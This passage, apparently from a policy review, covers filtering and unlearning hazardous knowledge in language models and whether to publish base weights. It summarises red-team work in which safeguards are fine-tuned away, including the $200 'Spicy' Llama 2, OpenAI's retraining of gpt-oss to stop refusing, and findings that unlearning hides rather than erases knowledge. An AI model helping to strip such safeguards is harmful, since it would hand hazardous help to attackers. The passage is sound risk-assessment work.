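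However, the fourth row describes training by the developer, who still has the copies. The copies absorb most of what the model relearns, and the developer then deletes them. Someone who downloads the published model doesn't have the copies, so the last row is a better guide to what happens after release. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, accuracy returned almost exactly to its level after deletion alone. The further training seems to have undone the RMU step and little else. The training data contained no life sciences, so REX must have left much of the knowledge in the weights, hiding a good deal more than it removed.

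Building removable parts into the network from the start of pretraining avoids this problem, because the knowledge never has to be moved. Roland and colleagues give each sensitive subject its own module, which a developer can leave out. With a single training run, they get results close to those of separately filtered models. Their retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that more would partly restore the removed knowledge. This approach may also tolerate labelling errors better than filtering does. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), hazardous examples that the labels had missed still mostly changed the removable part of the network.

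### Whether a model must know what it refuses

A model that lacks hazardous knowledge might refuse less precisely. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model needs to know the answer it is refusing to give. They continued pretraining tuned models on biology text in which a special marker preceded each hazardous sentence. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent. When the model is deployed, the company running it never supplies the marker.

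With ordinary refusal training, Qwen2.5 14B refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions, while the marked version refused 33. The marked version also kept far more general knowledge, scoring 74.2% against 47.9%, but it answered more of the hazardous questions correctly, 17.9% against 1.9%.

To test whether knowledge was the cause, the researchers varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. They measured

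selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

so a model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of harmless ones scores 0.75. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a moderate correlation of 0.54.

That doesn't show that a filtered model would refuse badly. Every model in the experiment had learned the subject in pretraining, and the least knowledgeable ones had then trained on wrong answers to as many as 70% of the questions. That training may make harmless and hazardous questions harder to tell apart in a way that never learning the subject would not. Rathi and Radford made a more direct comparison and found the opposite. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. Perhaps a model only has to recognise a subject to refuse questions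 about it, which takes much less knowledge than answering them. Their models were small and medicine is only a proxy for hazardous subjects, so the disagreement remains unresolved for large models and real hazards.

Marking is unsuitable for open-weight models. It keeps the hazardous knowledge in the network by design, and Lee, Han and Yun exclude attackers who have the weights from their threat model.

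### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering has worked well on biology but poorly on harmful behaviour in general. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiments, training only on the safest text made harmful requests slightly more successful. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to retrain for harm. They suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model trained without them can't easily infer it, whereas a model needs no such fact to be abusive or willing to help with a crime.

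This explains the earlier toxicity results fairly well. Filtering made GPT-2 write toxic text less often, but no filter can remove everything a model needs to write an insult, since the words and attitudes appear throughout ordinary writing. Toxicity filtering is meant to change what a model tends to do, and the experiment with 4chan data suggested that later training can do that at least as well.

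Persuasive skill is even harder to keep out of a model by filtering its training data. A propaganda article uses the same techniques as an honest opinion piece, and the harm often lies in a false identity or false claim that the user supplies. To make a model bad at persuasion, a developer would have to remove most political argument and advertising, which would also make the model bad at a lot of legitimate writing.

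Computer security falls between these cases. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2% with little loss of general knowledge, so particular facts about attacks can be suppressed. But those questions mostly test recall. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and a model learns that skill from ordinary code. A filter strict enough to remove the skill would also ruin the model as a programming assistant.

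Filtering is therefore most useful against harms that depend on specific facts that appear in few documents and are hard to infer or look up. Some hazardous biology fits that description, but much of the material in these experiments came from published papers, which a model with a search tool could read.

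## What this means for publishing base weights

If a base model still contains hazardous knowledge, publishing its weights probably adds little danger when the safety-tuned version is already public, because outsiders can easily remove the tuned model's refusals and get a more capable assistant than the base model. The base weights matter much more if the tuned version is available only through the developer's own service, or if its safeguards are hard to undo.

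### The argument against release

The argument has four premises:

1. Base weights contain the hazardous knowledge that the model picked up in pretraining.
2. They have had little or no refusal training, so an attacker has no safeguard to remove.
3. Anyone who can run the model can get at the knowledge cheaply with a suitable prompt.
4. Nobody can recall the weights after publication.

If all four are true, publication permanently gives attackers knowledge that a safety-tuned model would have withheld.

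Base and tuned models get similar test scores, which supports the claim about knowledge. How much this matters depends on the size of the model. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the difference in dangerous ability between Llama models with and without their refusals grows with size. Even a large model's knowledge may be of limited use to a novice, as the laboratory trial suggested.

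The claim about refusals is less true than it used to be, because some recent base models already refuse most harmful requests. But a developer can't rely on these refusals, because they can depend on how the model's reply begins.

A skilled user can prompt a base model with little effort, though the answers tend to lack detail. Running the model may be expensive. Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives a minimum of 600 gigabytes of graphics memory for the compressed version, which requires at least four of Nvidia's data-centre processors. A home computer can run much smaller models, but they contain less knowledge. An attacker could also rent hardware or use a company that hosts open-weight models, an option that Hadley (2026) mentions in *Guardrails Under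 Test*.

Hardly anyone disputes that published weights can't be recalled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A published model may also become more dangerous years later if someone finds a better way to bring out its abilities. These risks make a mistaken release more serious, but they don't show that any particular release is a mistake.

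Tuned weights contain the same knowledge as base weights and are just as hard to withdraw once published. The case against publishing base weights in particular therefore depends on their weaker refusals and how easy they are to prompt.

### An early experiment with Llama 2

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tried to show the danger of open weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* At an MIT hackathon, 17 people played terrorists trying to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. They asked two versions of Llama 2 70B openly malicious questions and could also search the web.

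The version the paper calls "Base" was Meta's safety-tuned chat model, not a pretrained one. The other, "Spicy", was a version an outside developer had tuned to answer without regard to ethics. Gopal and colleagues trained it further on virology papers, which did not appreciably change its abilities. The experiment therefore compared a safety-tuned model with something close to a helpful-only one, and provides no direct evidence about base models.

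The chat model refused almost every openly malicious request, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found the Spicy version much more helpful. In the one to three hours available, nobody got enough information to obtain the virus, though one person came close. The models also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

The main objection is that no group worked with a search engine alone. Without such a group, the experiment can't show how much either model added to what participants could have found online, which is part of what marginal risk means. Gopal and colleagues reply that a model lets people judge quickly whether a plan is feasible, and that this ease affects what people do. They don't claim the information is otherwise unobtainable. Their argument is plausible, but it also needs a comparison group, to show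 how long the same work takes without a model.

The paper's cost estimates have held up better. Tuning the Spicy version cost about $200, while renting enough computing power to train Llama 2 70B would have cost between $3 million and $6 million, at least 15,000 times as much. It is unclear from the paper whether the $200 went toward removing refusals from the chat model or turning the pretrained model into a compliant assistant.

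### When the tuned weights are already public

The marginal risk of a release depends on what people can already get. If H(S) is the expected harm when everyone has access to a set of models and other resources S, the marginal risk of adding a base model b is

H(S ∪ {b}) − H(S)

If S already includes the tuned version of the same network, adding b changes little, because someone who wants the network's hazardous knowledge can remove the tuned version's refusals. This is the most serious objection to withholding base weights, and recent evidence has strengthened it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) adds that this used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible.

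Some tuned models need little if any alteration before they will help with hazardous tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Withholding the base version of such a model would add very little protection.

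However, removing refusals can leave defects. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes existing helpful-only models that still failed to comply fully with harmful requests, expressed regret after answering or followed operators' instructions poorly. Simple training against refusals often led to the same problems. A base model has fewer refusals to remove, so starting from one may help a determined attacker avoid these defects. It is unclear how much this would help, since Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss's refusal rate down to nearly zero without lowering its scores on difficult science questions.

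Withholding the base weights makes more sense when the tuned model is available only as a hosted service, because S then contains neither set of weights. It would also make sense if developers could make safeguards in tuned weights last. For example, a developer who used unlearning on a finished model would defeat its purpose by also publishing the earlier checkpoint. Casper and colleagues expect that such methods can at best make harmful retraining laborious, since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Publishing the base weights doesn't defeat filtering of the pretraining text, because filtering affects both the base and tuned models.

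### Skills that come from later training

Tuned weights may also be more dangerous than base weights because later training teaches a model to carry out long tasks with software tools. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's failures on hacking exercises came from weakness in these general skills rather than a lack of security knowledge. The model misjudged time limits, used its tools poorly and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A base model has had little or no training in these skills.

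An attacker could supply the missing training, but doing so is expensive and may not work well. OpenAI's researchers used the company's own methods to train gpt-oss on security exercises, and its score on the hardest set rose only slightly, within the margin of error. They attribute this partly to the extensive training in general agent skills that the model had already received. An attacker with only the base weights would have to reproduce that earlier training first.

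The difference is likely to grow as developers put more effort into the later stages of training. According to *Inkling*, Unsloth's guide to running the models, Inkling-2-Small, released in November 2026, had a lot of reinforcement learning for coding tasks. For harms that depend mainly on knowledge or writing, a skilled user might still find the base version nearly as useful.

### Effort and unskilled users

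People who favour withholding base weights can reply that small obstacles still deter misuse. Many people who would ask a model for harmful help would never retrain one, and each extra step makes some of them give up. On this view, publishing a model that rarely refuses is a mistake even if experts could produce one themselves.

The reply is reasonable, but it applies more to tuned weights than to base weights, which unskilled users would struggle to use. Their easiest option is to download a free chat model whose refusals someone else has already removed. Keeping tuned weights private would do far more to hinder casual misuse than keeping base weights private.

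A skilled person could still tune a base model to comply with every request and share it with unskilled users. Such sharing has already done serious harm with image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Publishing the base version of a text model would add to this risk mainly if no tuned version that was as easy to modify were already public.

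### Who publishes base versions

Developers differ over this, and the same company may publish the base version of one model but not of another.

| Model | Developer | Base weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | Yes, with a checkpoint from each training stage |
| Ministral 3 8B | Mistral | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | No |
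| Inkling | Thinking Machines | None listed |

In this small sample, the published base models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the two largest models have no public base version. Developers may be cautious about releasing larger base models, but their motive could as easily be commercial, since a strong base model would help competitors build their own assistants. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish neither the base nor the safety-tuned weights of their most capable models.

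In announcements, "base" can mean a starting point for other developers rather than an untuned model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Thinking Machines' description of Inkling as "a good open-weights base for customization". The weights the company published are those of the tuned model, in two file formats.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered two questions before releasing the weights. The first was whether attackers could train gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A model has High capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat.

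Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like the released one from scratch. They started from a near-final tuned checkpoint and trained it to stop refusing. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve hacking exercises. On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the experts' baseline of 20%.

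To assess marginal risk, OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. To assess absolute risk, it compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had judged to be below High capability. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. In SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1. It never beat o3 in cybersecurity.

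The researchers concluded that gpt-oss would add at most slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology. The comparison probably overstates how much it adds, because they didn't retrain the three rival models in the same way.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including most of the urgent ones. METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compares with other models, but not whether it was below OpenAI's own limit. METR wasn't asked to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

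The study also doesn't directly measure the risk of publishing the base version, because OpenAI started from a tuned checkpoint. An attacker with only the base weights would also have to add the reasoning and tool training, so the results are probably a reasonable upper limit for most attackers.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026, and explained the decision about two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. A model no more capable than existing models could still make harmful abilities easier to use, so the company also considered Inkling's handling of images and sound, how easily people could customise it, and how accessible it was.

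Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the model to estimate its worst-case abilities. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

The general scores in the model card are consistent with this. Inkling scored 29.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, compared with 40.1% for GLM-5.2. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, it scored 63.8%, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2. These scores are only indirect evidence, because a model could be weaker than its rivals overall and still be stronger in hazardous biology. The card gives no scores for biology or weapons tests. It acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased indirectly,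 and it advises developers to add their own filters rather than rely on refusals alone.

So both companies were willing to publish tuned weights without assuming that the refusals would last. The same reasoning could justify publishing a base version, as long as someone had tested what a capable attacker could turn it into.

### A baseline that moves

Comparing each release with the models already available has an obvious weakness, which is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers consider a model acceptable if its dangerous abilities exceed those of the best existing open-weight model by no more than 3%. After ten such releases in a row, the best open-weight model could be

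1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

times as capable as at the start, although no single release looked like a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's test and adds that nobody outside the company oversees the baseline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had released comparable models without comparable evaluations, so the least careful developers can set the standard for the others.

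Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. When the baseline moves this quickly, a finding of little marginal risk is almost no evidence of whether the total risk is acceptable.

In principle, a developer could solve the problem with a fixed limit, deciding in advance which abilities rule out open release regardless of what others have published. But withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available, so a fixed limit works best when most developers follow it.

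### What researchers and independent developers gain

Much of what researchers know about safety tuning comes from public base weights. Without them, outsiders couldn't have found that base models sometimes refuse, or compared hazardous knowledge before and after tuning. Tests of filtering also depend on base models, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models for others to study. Open weights of any kind help safety research. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

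Independent developers use base weights to build models for particular fields. Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B, for example, is a Llama base model adapted to cybersecurity. A developer who starts from a base model doesn't inherit another company's choices about style and refusals. But tuned weights are enough for many developers. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes Inkling as meant to be fine-tuned for particular fields, even though it has no public base version.

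Some of the research could go ahead without full publication. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's fine-tuning service for safety research on open-weight models. A developer could give researchers access to a base model in the same way and monitor its use. The drawback, as with GPT-2's staged release, is that the company chooses who studies its model.

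The case for publishing base weights is therefore strongest for small and medium-sized models, whose tuned versions are usually public anyway and which researchers can afford to run. For a very large model with dangerous abilities, fewer outsiders could use the weights and a mistake would do more harm.

### Rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose AI models and has no separate category for models before safety tuning. Developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. If it does, they must evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

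A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token, and Hugging Face reports that it was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

or slightly above the limit. The same estimate for the largest Olmo 3 base model comes to about a tenth of that. Pretraining usually accounts for most of the total, so a base model and its tuned version will normally fall on the same side of the limit. The presence or absence of refusals makes no difference to the count.

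American policy has also treated base and safety-tuned models alike at times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined dual-use foundation models by their dangerous abilities, whether or not their developers had added safeguards against misuse. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Trump administration now has a voluntary safety review for new models. Little is known about it, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. If so, it also excludes published base weights. MacCarthy argues that the exclusion is a mistake.

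The government has been much stricter with some hosted models. Khawam (2026) describes one case in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. A developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights.

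Most proposals for new rules cover open-weight models in general. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which found no commonly adopted safety standards for these models, proposes tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. Gopal and colleagues would make developers who release weights liable for catastrophic damage, whoever caused it, and require them to buy insurance. Premiums would depend on what a model could do, so a base model with little knowledge of biology would be cheap to insure, while a highly capable model would be expensive even if its developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests.
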